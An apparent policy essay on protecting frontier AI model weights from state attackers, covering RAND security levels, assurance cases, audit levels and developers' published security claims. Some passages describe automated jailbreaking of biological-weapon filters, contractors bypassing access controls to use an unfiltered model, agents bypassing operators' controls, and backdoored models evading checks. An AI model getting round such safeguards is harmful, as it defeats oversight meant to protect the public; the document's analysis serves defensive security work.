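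AI mostly lets testers cover more of a system and repeat their tests more often. A developer can attack its whole system again after every software update, whereas a bank's last full test may be three years old. Models can also read large amounts of code. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. An ordinary test could now include a stock of new zero-days for the first time.

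If defenders find flaws this quickly, the lifetimes that Ablon and Bogart measured may shrink, and states may lose part of their stockpiles. But states can search with AI too, so a developer has an advantage only while its own model is better than any a state can use. It would lose that advantage if a state stole the model. AI would also have had difficulty finding the flaws in the chip registers that Triangulation used, because no available code referred to those registers.

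Running more copies of a model is less useful than it looks, because the copies have the same training and tend to overlook the same things. Using models from several developers would help somewhat.

AI testers can also do little to simulate attacks that rely on manipulating people or getting into buildings. A model can write a convincing phishing email and could perhaps play a job applicant in a video interview, but it can't threaten a technician's family, carry a memory card past a guard or replace a power supply. AI testing will therefore produce the most new evidence about ordinary hacking, where RAND's experts already disagreed least.

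A developer can check how well any human or AI substitute for a state attacker performs by having it attack an old system that a state is known to have breached. For example, testers could be given an iPhone with software from 2022 and several months to find a way in as good as the one used in Operation Triangulation. If they fail, their failure to breach the developer's own servers should count as only weak evidence that a state would fail too. This check is harder to run fairly with language models, because Kaspersky's account of the operation is probably in their training data. The test would have to use an operation that became public after the model's training ended.

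## Assurance cases, certification and audit

A developer that wants to claim SL5 might have a red-team report, a proof about a small kernel, a measured cap on outgoing data and the opinions of thirty experts. Each concerns different attacks and holds under different conditions, so the developer still has to explain how together they show that the system can resist a state. Engineers in other fields make this kind of argument in an assurance case. The practice spread in Britain after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988 and a public inquiry recommended that operators write a safety case for every offshore installation.

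### Claims, evidence and defeaters

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), by the software-assurance specialists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, describes a strict form of the method. The case is a tree, with the top claim at the root, sub-claims below it and evidence at the leaves. An author who splits a claim into sub-claims must also show that together they are enough to establish it. Without this step, a case could have excellent evidence for every sub-claim and still fail to establish the top claim because a sub-claim was missing.

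Bloomfield and Rushby also separate a measurement from the conclusion someone wants to draw from it. For example, a technician may find that a device let through at most 250 kilobits per second during a month of tests. The developer wants to conclude that data will never leave the building faster than that in the next two years. That follows only if the installed device is the same as the tested one, nobody can change its settings, and the data has no other way out.

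A defeater is a reason why a step in the argument might fail. Some defeaters contradict a claim directly, such as a second cable that was missing from the building plans. Others remove the reason for believing it, such as the discovery that the technician tested the wrong model of device. The author has to look for defeaters and record the outcome of each. Evidence may refute it, or the author may have to change the system or weaken the claim. The author records any remaining doubt in the case as a residual doubt, which somebody has to accept openly. Bloomfield and Rushby want the author to continue until no credible doubt could change the decision.

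A claim about OC5 probably can't meet that standard. RAND assumes that states have attack methods nobody has published, and a developer can't refute a doubt about a method it doesn't know. The developer can limit what such a method would achieve, for example by capping bandwidth, but some serious doubt will remain.

An assurance case can be worse than none if its authors don't look for defeaters. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had rated the type of fire that probably destroyed it as improbable, and the independent adviser had approved their work without checking it properly. An AI developer could make the same mistake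 by assuming its system is secure against state attackers because it has never caught a spy.

### A case for two years against a state

Anyone who claims that a top-tier state attacker will probably not obtain "these weights" within two years first has to define the terms. "These weights" should cover every copy of the model, including those in backups and on the training system. The attacker is one OC5 operation. "Probably not" has to mean that the chance of theft is below 50%, although a government might demand a much lower one.

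RAND's nine categories of attack supply a first set of sub-claims:

| Attack category | Sub-claim | Rests mainly on | Also depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Hostile code can't send the weights out | Physical limit on the link, proof for a small kernel | Testing of the unverified software |
| Compromising credentials | No stolen login is enough | Testing | Judgement about staff |
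| Undermining access control | Nobody can forge permission | Proof | Judgement about hidden backdoors |
| Bypassing the main defences | No forgotten copy or weaker entrance exists | Testing | Judgement about what the search missed |
| AI-specific attacks | Queries don't reveal the weights or run hostile code | Physical limit on output | Testing of the software that handles queries |
| Indirect access to data or networks | Nothing useful leaks through emissions, wiretaps or the air gap | Physical measurement, cryptography | Judgement about unknown channels |
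| Physical intrusion | Nobody enters unnoticed or carries data out | Testing | Judgement about armed force |
| Supply chain | No sabotaged part gives access to the weights | Judgement | Testing of samples |
| Human intelligence | Recruited staff can't take the weights | Judgement | Testing with a volunteer traitor |

Four of these sub-claims rest mainly on proof or physical limits, but none rests on them alone, and seven of the nine depend partly on judgement. For access control, for example, engineers can prove that nobody without the right key can get past the software that checks permissions. But that proof assumes the hardware works as specified, so it doesn't hold if the supplier has hidden a backdoor in it.

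Some of the tests don't need a state attacker. To check its search for forgotten copies of the weights, a developer can hide ten decoy copies around its network and see how many its security team finds. Even if the team finds all ten, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share it would miss is 26%. More decoys would lower this limit, provided they are as hard to find as the real copies.

The human branch is the hardest to support. Suppose that 20 employees can handle the weights, that a state has a 5% chance of recruiting each of them within two years, and that these chances are independent. The chance that it recruits at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If a theft needs two recruits, the chance falls to

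1 − 0.95^20 − 20 × 0.05 × 0.95^19 ≈ 0.26, or 26%

Requiring two people to cooperate therefore helps a great deal. But if the chance of recruiting each employee is 10% instead of 5%, the result is 61%, and the top claim is false. The developer cannot determine by testing which figure is right, because a hired team is not allowed to bribe or blackmail anyone.

Now suppose that the other eight branches are excellent and each has only a 1% chance of failing. If the branches fail independently, and any failure is enough for a theft, the overall chance of theft is

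| Chance of recruiting each employee | Other eight branches at 1% each | Other eight branches perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 26% |
| 10% | 64% | 61% |

The top claim can be no stronger than its weakest branch. Perfecting eight branches lowers the chance of theft by only a few percentage points. A small change in one guess determines whether the claim is true. RAND likewise says that spending more on defences against unauthorised code does not make up for gaps in physical security or in defences against recruited staff.

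The split into nine categories also has a defeater, because an attack can span more than one category. A developer might argue that a stolen login is harmless because the thief would also have to be in the building, and that an intruder is harmless because he would also need a login. Each argument is sound on its own, but together they fail against a state that sends an intruder with a stolen login. The author therefore has to check combinations of categories as well as each category separately.

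### Starting from the loss instead of the attack

A list of attacks can include only those its compilers know about. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study accidents, starts instead from the loss that analysts want to prevent. They draw a diagram of everybody and everything that controls the system, then ask how each control action could lead to the loss if it were done wrongly, left out, or done at the wrong time.

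Approving an outgoing transfer is one control action in a data centre. It is dangerous if the file contains weights, whether the approver took a bribe, misread the label or used a hacked screen. Analysts can therefore require a fixed limit on how much data the outgoing link carries, whoever approves the transfer, without listing every way an approval could go wrong. An assurance case can likewise have one branch for each way that weights could leave the building. There are fewer exits than ways in, and engineers can measure some of the exits.

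Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, applied STPA to an AI data centre facing a state attacker. Comer works for RAND, and Young has helped adapt the method to security. They started with a generic design and the steps that the data centre had to carry out, then removed every step and feature they could do without. The result was a special-purpose facility with fixed software, no networking, few people on site, strict limits on physical deliveries, and users who can tolerate delays. It closely resembles the inference facility that RAND proposed in August 2026. Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited benefit.

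Comer and Young claim in their presentation that STPA helped executives agree on a strategy in two days instead of two months, and they include praise from an executive. They report no comparison of how well the resulting design resists attack, which would be hard to make before the design is built. STPA gives no probability of theft, and its results depend on the diagram, which won't show a power supply as an exit if nobody knows that it leaks information. Comer and Young say that the work needs subject experts, and a facilitator wherever the analysts depart much from the standard procedure.

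### Did proof ever replace penetration testing?

Governments have certified high-security computer systems since the 1980s, and two of their schemes had top levels that required formal proofs. The US Defense Department published the first, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, better known as the Orange Book, in 1983. The highest of its seven classes was A1.

For A1, the developer had to write a formal model of its security policy and a formal specification of the system, then show that the specification obeyed the model, with proofs wherever possible. It only had to argue informally that the code matched the specification. Evaluators also had to attack the system and find it resistant to penetration. The text suggests that they use the comparison between specification and code to plan their attacks, so the formal work was meant to improve the tests.

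The Orange Book's guidelines for level A1 call for at least three testers, who work for three to six months and spend at least 50 hours each on the machine, or at least 150 hours in total. An OC5 operation has about 1.8 million working hours a year, 12,000 times as many. For the levels that might follow A1, the Orange Book expected proofs that reach down to the source code, as seL4's later did. It expected testing to continue even then, with test cases generated from the formal specification.

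The *Common Criteria*, an international standard, replaced the Orange Book and its European counterparts from the late 1990s. At its highest level, EAL7, the developer has to supply a formal policy model and formal descriptions of the system's functions and high-level design. The evaluators then run their own tests, search for vulnerabilities and try to exploit them, to determine whether the product resists an attacker with "high" attack potential. EAL6 requires the same vulnerability analysis with less formal proof, so the extra proofs at EAL7 don't exempt the product from any of these attacks. The Orange Book didn't let a proof replace penetration testing either.

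"High" attack potential in the *Common Criteria* is far below OC5. Under the general scoring method, evaluators give each attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. A product resists "high" attack potential if every attack the evaluators find scores at least 25 points. A product could therefore pass even if the evaluators knew of a flaw that one expert could exploit in seven months with public information and ordinary equipment, because more than six months of work scores 19 and an expert scores 6.

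Evaluators can also miss easier attacks. In 2024 Thomas Roche, of the French security company NinjaLab, extracted secret keys from Infineon security chips by measuring their electromagnetic emissions. He wrote that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 of the highest-level Common Criteria evaluations. The evaluators specialized in this kind of attack, and the product was a single small chip.

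EAL7 is practical only for simple products. The Dutch company Fox-IT has obtained it for a data diode, and that certificate could serve as one piece of evidence in a larger assurance case.

### What the SL5 documents would have a developer test

RAND's benchmarks are cumulative, so a developer at SL5 must also run the tests for SL3 and SL4. None of these tests simulates an OC5 operation. RAND also refers to existing government standards. SL3 includes the US rules for sensitive but unclassified information held by contractors (NIST SP 800-171), SL4 includes the strictest level of the federal programme for approving cloud services (FedRAMP High), and SL5 includes protection equivalent to that of top-secret intelligence.

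Meeting the demanding SL5 requirement doesn't show that a system would withstand state attackers. RAND's own examples of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy investment include several US intelligence agencies, which had this kind of protection.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 draft as additions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Their guidance for one control, SA-11 ("Developer Testing and Evaluation"), concerns components rather than the whole system. It covers detecting counterfeits and checking the origin, configuration and physical condition of parts. Under another control, the developer tests a sample of AI chips before accepting them, checking that the host computer can't read a chip's protected memory, that the chip can prove its identity, and that it rejects unsigned code.

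These tests can reveal a faulty design, since every chip of that design has the same fault. They are much weaker against a state that tampers with a few chips. Suppose a developer buys 100,000 chips and a state has altered ten of them. A random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including an altered one. For a 95% chance, the developer would have to test about 26,000 chips, and the testers would still have to recognise the alteration.

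The draft also includes tests of whether data can get out, but the developer decides how often to run them. Its guidance does not include simulating a state operation. However, version 0.1 is only a partial standard. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete version on existing high-security baselines, and one of those, FedRAMP High, already requires penetration testing.

Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that a facility meets the physical requirements. The draft lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Refusing to certify a new building could delay a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so the company has a strong reason to want its officer to approve the building.

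### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent auditors should verify AI companies' safety and security claims. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

| Level | Length | Access | Rough cost | What the auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
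| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Part of the systems' inner workings, internal records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they didn't sample, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Compromised monitoring or hardware supply chains, collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new evasion methods, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

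AAL-1 is the highest level in current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment begins soon. They call the cost estimates very uncertain. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from more demand for audits.

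The AALs measure how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, while RAND's security levels measure how capable an attacker the developer can withstand. An AAL-4 audit could establish with great confidence that a developer has reached only SL3, while a report of SL5 from an AAL-1 audit would be very weak evidence. Each higher AAL mainly makes it harder for the company to mislead its auditors. An SL5 claim needs that protection, but even an honest company can be wrong about what a state can do, and its auditors can make the same mistake.

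AAL-3 auditors would assume that nobody has compromised the hardware supply chain. An OC5 attacker may have compromised it, so an SL5 claim needs AAL-4, at least for the hardware. AAL-4 auditors would destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering, although a small sample would probably miss ten altered chips among 100,000.

A state could also try to recruit the auditors. In the earlier example, it had a 26% chance of recruiting two of 20 employees. If ten auditors received the same access and were as easy to recruit, its chance of recruiting two of the 30 people would be 45%. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality. A developer could go further and let auditors inspect logs and devices without handling the weights, but the auditors' conclusions would then depend more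 on equipment that others control.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. An assurance case makes this practical because it already links each assumption to the claims that rely on it. Replacing the device that limits outgoing data, for example, removes support from every claim that relied on it until somebody tests the new device.

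### Standards for an auditor to use

Auditors need agreed criteria, but the usual ones fit AI badly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards with the needs of a site that trains advanced models. It finds that many of their controls still apply, but that none were designed for this purpose. Ordinary data centres inspect traffic as it enters and leaves. In a training cluster, most traffic flows between AI chips, over links with no inspection point. Existing standards also cover checkpoints inadequately. These are copies of a model that developers save during training so they can resume after a fault, and anyone who steals one has stolen the model. As a result, companies improvise their own sets of controls without a proven basis for assessing them.

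NIST's draft SP 800-239 analyses the threats and security gaps in AI data centres by comparing them with high-performance computing systems, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. The draft is voluntary, and NIST accepted comments until 25 September 2026. NIST describes it as groundwork for later guidelines, so it can't yet serve as a test of SL5. Mondaq notes that other NIST publications began as guidance and later became requirements in government contracts.

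For a July 2026 workshop, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on the SL5 draft, RAND's SL3 standard and its own analysis. A member of NIST's AI centre presented a framework for data-centre security standards in another talk. The SL5 draft and the SL3 standard both adapt the same NIST catalogue, which should make it easier for one auditor to check a company against both.

### Who could confirm an SL5 claim?

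Whoever confirms an SL5 claim has to understand the developer's systems, know what leading states can do, and have no stake in the result. The developer understands its own systems but has a stake in the result. A good commercial auditor might understand the systems and have no stake, but only intelligence agencies and people with access to their secrets are likely to know what leading states can do. Brundage and colleagues therefore expect AAL-4 to need government involvement and perhaps security clearances.

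In the United States, the obvious candidates are the National Security Agency (NSA), which attacks foreign systems and protects American ones, and NIST, which knows how to write and test standards. They already cooperate on AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST's centre for "super intelligence", the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA jointly wrote ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls. The practices don't set up a scheme for certifying security.

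Other industries offer some guidance, and RAND has studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors get companies to follow security standards. At US nuclear power plants, mock attackers regularly test the guards against a government-defined threat. But federal rules don't require operators to protect the plants against attacks by an enemy state, which are the government's responsibility. A similar division for AI would let auditors confirm resistance to a defined attacker below OC5, while the government dealt with stronger attackers. It would work less well against theft than against an armed assault, because the government can't respond to a theft that nobody has detected.

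An intelligence agency's approval also has a credibility problem. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted. A year later, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret key for predicting the output. In 2013 documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had kept such a key, and NIST later withdrew the method. Foreign governments and many citizens would remember this if the NSA declared a model secure, especially as the agency might prefer to keep secret a flaw that it could exploit in other systems.

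States are cautious about one another's certificates even for ordinary products. Under the main international agreement, members generally recognise *Common Criteria* certificates only up to EAL2, five levels below the top, although some European countries recognise higher levels for certain products. An SL5 certificate would concern a far more sensitive system. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AAL-4 audits may need representatives from several jurisdictions, for example to verify an agreement between the United States and China. But each country would then have to give a rival's experts some access to its most valuable models.

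Secrecy makes assurance cases and audits harder for the public to judge. A complete assurance case lists every assumption and unresolved doubt, so publishing it would show a state where to attack. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish a shortened or redacted report and give the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would then see the auditors' verdict but not most of the reasons for it.

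They would also need to know about the audits that failed. Suppose an auditor has a 20% chance of approving a weak system. A developer with a weak system that quietly tries three such auditors and publishes the best result has a 1 − 0.8^3, or 49%, chance of being approved at least once, if the auditors' mistakes are independent. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Companies could also announce each audit before it starts, as medical researchers register their trials. The published report could then include the attacker, the assets, the expiry date and the number of unresolved doubts, without details of the doubts that would help a thief.

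## What AI developers claim and decline to claim

AI developers already publish part of what such a report would contain. Most leading developers have a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous abilities the company watches for in its models and the protections it will add when a model acquires them. No developer discussed here claims in its framework that its systems resist top-priority state operations. Some claim to resist weaker attackers, list their controls or set goals for later. Anthropic also declines outright to promise a particular level of protection.

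### Claims to resist criminals

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards it calls the ASL-3 Standard (for "AI Safety Level"). The name resembles RAND's SL3, but Anthropic wrote its own definition. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes the standard as "suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers". The company had not established that Opus 4 needed this much protection, but could not rule out that it did. In its longer report on the measures, Anthropic expected that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

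Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), its safety framework at the time, set a standard meant to protect the model weights against activists, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, and state programmes that attack many targets with known techniques. The standard excluded state programmes that target Anthropic in particular, along with about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing. These exclusions covered all OC5 operations and probably most OC4 ones.

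Anthropic excluded these attackers because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. That expectation is reasonable for biological weapons, the main concern behind ASL-3, since a state with its own weapons laboratories would gain little from Opus 4. But a state might also want the weights to avoid the cost of training its own model, or to look for weaknesses to exploit in other people's copies. The exclusion also doesn't show whether such a state could steal the weights.

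Anthropic widened the exclusions on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, according to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). Until then it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. An insider counts as "sophisticated", whatever their skill, if they have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. RAND's OC3 category includes an insider with few resources and a lot of access, so a developer could meet ASL-3 without reaching SL3.

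ASL-3 covers some state attacks. The website AI for Less Suffering quotes a footnote in which Anthropic excludes nation-states unless their attack chains (the sequences of steps and flaws an intruder uses) are "non-novel". A state that relied on phishing and an old flaw, as CISA's testers did against a federal agency, would be in scope. A state can choose to use a new method, though, and the claim would not cover that attack.

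xAI, the developer of Grok, now called SpaceXAI, made a bolder claim about non-state attackers. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it wrote that its security standards were "sufficient to prevent" a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. A draft from six months earlier had only expressed an intention to reach that standard. xAI did not limit the claim to most attackers or to likely outcomes, so a single theft by a criminal gang would refute it. By Herley's standard that is a merit, but the framework offers little evidence that the claim is true.

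Anthropic's wording is harder to refute. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic (2026) hopes to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Most attackers are amateurs and criminals, so the company could meet this description even if every capable intelligence service had stolen its model weights.

### Lists of controls

Anthropic published a non-binding list of planned ASL-3 controls in October 2024. It included approval by several people before anyone could access the weights, decoy weights that trigger an alarm when someone accesses them, and regular sweeps for listening devices. The company also planned to hire red teams to simulate disloyal employees and sabotaged software suppliers. When it activated the ASL-3 standard, it counted more than 100 controls.

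One of these controls was a preliminary limit on outgoing bandwidth. Anthropic expected that it could eventually set the limit low enough to make it very difficult to extract the weights before anyone noticed, even for an attacker who had taken over much of its network. This argument could hold to some extent against a state, because it relies on a physical limit on data transfer. But Anthropic did not publish the speed of the outgoing link or the size of the weights, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

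OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) lists security controls for models with "High" capabilities, such as restricted access, supplier checks, several layers of defence and outside audits, but it does not name an attacker that these controls must defeat. OpenAI had not yet written a security standard for models with "Critical" capabilities, and it promised to halt further development of any such model until it had. Outsiders can check that promise more easily than a claim that a model's security can withstand state attackers. But OpenAI decides when a standard is good enough, and it could again list controls without naming an attacker.

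Even an honest developer can be wrong about its own controls. Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* (2026) in February and has since undertaken to publish a new assessment every three to six months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that a later report corrected an earlier one. It also describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw to obtain an access key and ran models outside their assigned work. One of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, was available to them for about two weeks without filters that block biological requests.

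Anthropic cut off the contractors' access to Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip in April 2026, but the route had been open for several weeks. Nobody took any weights or entered the core network, so the incident doesn't contradict the claim about theft. However, these intruders were far less capable than a state, and a state would try to make sure nobody could tip off the company.

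rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, points to gaps in monitoring inside the company, where after-the-fact checks still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. The post also explains that the public Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5, but with filters that block more requests. A thief who copied the public model's weights would therefore have the restricted model too, because the filters are separate software.

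### Recommendations for the whole industry

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. The old version included a promise to pause if the company couldn't put the required protections in place in time. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic moved protection at RAND's SL4 into the second group and dropped the promise to pause, but did not lower any of its existing protections.

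Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, links SL4 to two kinds of model. One could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team needs to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The other could automate the work of large research teams, including Anthropic's own. Before developing a model of the second kind, a company should argue convincingly that no attackers, "including those backed by top-tier states", will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights.

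SL4 looks too low for a state that knows of a model able to automate research. SL4 is meant for standard state operations, but such a state would probably make stealing the model a top priority, which would make the operation OC5. Anthropic leaves room for adjustment, because it writes "roughly in line with RAND SL4" and wants the requirement to depend on the strongest plausible attacker.

That attacker need not include every state. Under Anthropic's recommendation, developers subject to the same credible safety regime don't have to treat one another as threats to their weights, presumably because a thief bound by the same rules would handle the model safely. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, but a government that wants to keep other countries from getting its country's best model would need a stricter claim.

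The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) also recommends RAND security levels to the whole industry. It recommends security generally in line with SL2 for most of the dangerous capabilities it covers, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. These recommendations apply to models that reach a given threshold, so they don't show how secure Google's present systems are. Neither Google nor Anthropic recommends SL5 for any capability.

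Other companies describe their highest level in more general terms. In its February 2025 framework, Microsoft wrote that it would protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders. For critical-risk models, it expected to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on bandwidth, and acknowledged that current security practices needed more work first. That month, Meta promised protection against hacking and theft at its highest risk level only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta decides what is practicable, so it would be hard to show that it had broken this promise.

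G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, set a bolder goal in its 2025 framework. The highest of the four security levels calls for protection strong enough to resist determined, state-supported attempts to steal a model's weights. The requirement applies to future models that cross a certain threshold, so G42 has committed to this protection without claiming to have achieved it. RAND had written the year before that SL5 was not currently possible, so G42 may have promised more than anyone knew how to deliver. Its wording would also cover a minor operation by a minor state, which is much easier to resist.

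### Anthropic's experiments with extreme security

Anthropic has gone beyond recommendations by trying out some of the measures that SL5 would require. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of its former goals, says the company may at some point be targeted by "the world's best-resourced attackers". In February 2026, Anthropic proposed a small mock research environment with isolated networks, continuous vetting of staff in sensitive roles, and a pilot in which even its own researchers could reach models only through an interface that hides the weights.

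The company had begun work on the mock environment by April. In May, it postponed the first results from mid-May to the end of September so that the staff could work on ordinary security improvements. It also wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might already exist.

By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure how much the environments would reduce productivity. It had not focused on the physical security they need, and it did not publish the productivity figures. It planned to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments "in the near future". This fits RAND's view that isolation is practical for a facility that only runs models.

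In a second project, aimed at sabotage, Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. This would make it easier to detect an attacker who secretly replaced or altered the model after training. The company now adds digital signatures to all internal traffic of this kind, and these have revealed one rare and harmless error. The check doesn't protect against theft, and it can't detect sabotage during training, because a model with a hidden backdoor would still produce answers from the expected weights.

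Anthropic's remaining, broader security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. In October 2026 it added the physical security of data centres to that goal. The company considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but with a July deadline for this one, there could be several months when the model is worth a top-priority operation and the improvements are unfinished.

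### A better substitute for expert jailbreakers

Anthropic has also set itself the goal of developing an internal method that finds better jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programme combined. It wrote in February 2026 that it might have to stop people more sophisticated than it could simulate with its usual methods, which include paying outsiders for jailbreaks. It said the new method might let it stay ahead of "even state-sponsored threat actors with large teams".

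In October it declared the goal met. An automated system had attacked three generations of the filters that block requests about biological weapons, using the same eight questions as the bounty programme. Across the 24 combinations of question and filter, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

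This is good evidence that the new attacker is better than the old ones. If the 24 results were independent, the upper 95% limit on the share of such contests that the new attacker would lose is about 12%. If results on the same question tend to agree, there are only eight independent results and the limit rises to 31%. A better attacker finds more weaknesses in the filters, but the contest doesn't measure how well the filters would withstand a state, which can build its own automated attacker. Anthropic benefits mainly because it can now repeat a demanding test whenever it changes a filter, but only if it fixes the weaknesses the test finds.

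### What Anthropic declines to promise

The clearest refusal to guarantee protection is in Anthropic's roadmap, where the company writes that it will keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are now but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". In its policy, it also declines to make guarantees about "continually adaptive attackers". Both statements concern misuse as well as theft.

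These refusals are easy to defend, since no available evidence would support such a guarantee against a state. But they are very broad, because the same sentence covers a student using someone else's jailbreak and an operation with a thousand experts, even though the company has much better evidence about the student. A refusal would be more useful if it specified the attackers for whom the evidence is insufficient, as the list of exclusions from ASL-3 did.

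The developers' statements fall into four groups:

| Kind of statement | Developer | Attacker named | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of resistance | Anthropic, ASL-3 | Non-state groups, states using known methods | "highly protected" against "most attackers" |
| Claim of resistance | xAI | Motivated non-state attackers | "sufficient to prevent" theft |
| Controls in place | Anthropic, ASL-3 | As above | More than 100 measures |
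| Controls in place | OpenAI, High | None | A list of measures |
| Future aim | Anthropic, roadmap | The best-resourced attackers | Exploration and prototypes |
| Future aim | Google DeepMind | Set by RAND level, up to SL4 | A recommendation to the industry |
| Future aim | G42, highest level | Attackers with state support | A requirement for later models |
| Future aim | Microsoft and Meta, highest levels | None | Likely measures, or whatever is practicable |
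| Future aim | OpenAI, Critical | None | A halt until a standard exists |
| Refusal to claim | Anthropic, roadmap and policy | Any future attacker | "cannot assure" |

### Cost, government help and secrecy

Security against states is a heavy burden on developers, largely because it slows research. Anthropic built its prototypes largely to measure this. Google DeepMind has warned since its first framework in 2024 that strong security can slow innovation and make models less accessible.

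Both companies also argue that one developer's security does little for the world if its competitors are easy to steal from. Anthropic writes in its policy that if a careful company paused while others went ahead, the least protected developers would set the pace. The argument is plausible for the overall risk from AI, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether Anthropic's own weights are safe, and any company could use it to put off an expensive security measure.

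Some protection may also be beyond a private company. Blockchain News' *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3 AI Safety* reports that Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 would probably require government help. A government can vet staff against secret records and warn a company about foreign operations. This is a good reason for a company not to claim SL5 without government help, but it doesn't explain why a company hasn't taken the steps that don't need it.

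Secrecy is a reason for publishing less evidence. Anthropic removes some details from its public roadmap and risk reports, partly so that attackers don't learn about its current defences. All full-time employees can read the full roadmap, however. Suppose that a company has 3,000 employees and that a state has a 0.1% chance of recruiting any one of them, independently of the others. The chance that it recruits at least one is

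1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95, or 95%

If only 200 people could read the document, the chance would be 18%. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with the rest. Withholding details from the public therefore protects against criminals better than against states, and it also deprives outside experts of information.

An outside reviewer could read the full text on the public's behalf. Anthropic's policy requires such a review when a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. Reviewers must have experience testing models for dangerous abilities, but the policy doesn't mention experience with state espionage. About once a year, another outsider checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether they worked.

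### What outsiders think of the claims

In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, published a review that scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Among other weaknesses, the companies had not quantified their security thresholds. The scores are based on the written frameworks, so a company with good security but a vague framework would score badly.

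A quantified threshold might be a less than 5% chance that an OC4 operation copies the weights within a year. "Highly protected" is much vaguer. A developer could use it without lying to describe a system that stops each attack 99% of the time or one that stops each attack 70% of the time. If the attacks are independent, the first system has a 95% chance of surviving five of them, and the second has a 17% chance.

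The criticism is fair for attackers on whom developers have data. For OC5, developers would have to rely on expert judgement, and RAND's experts disagreed too widely for a single estimate to mean much. But publishing an estimate would at least make a developer's claim clear, and other experts could say why they thought it was wrong.

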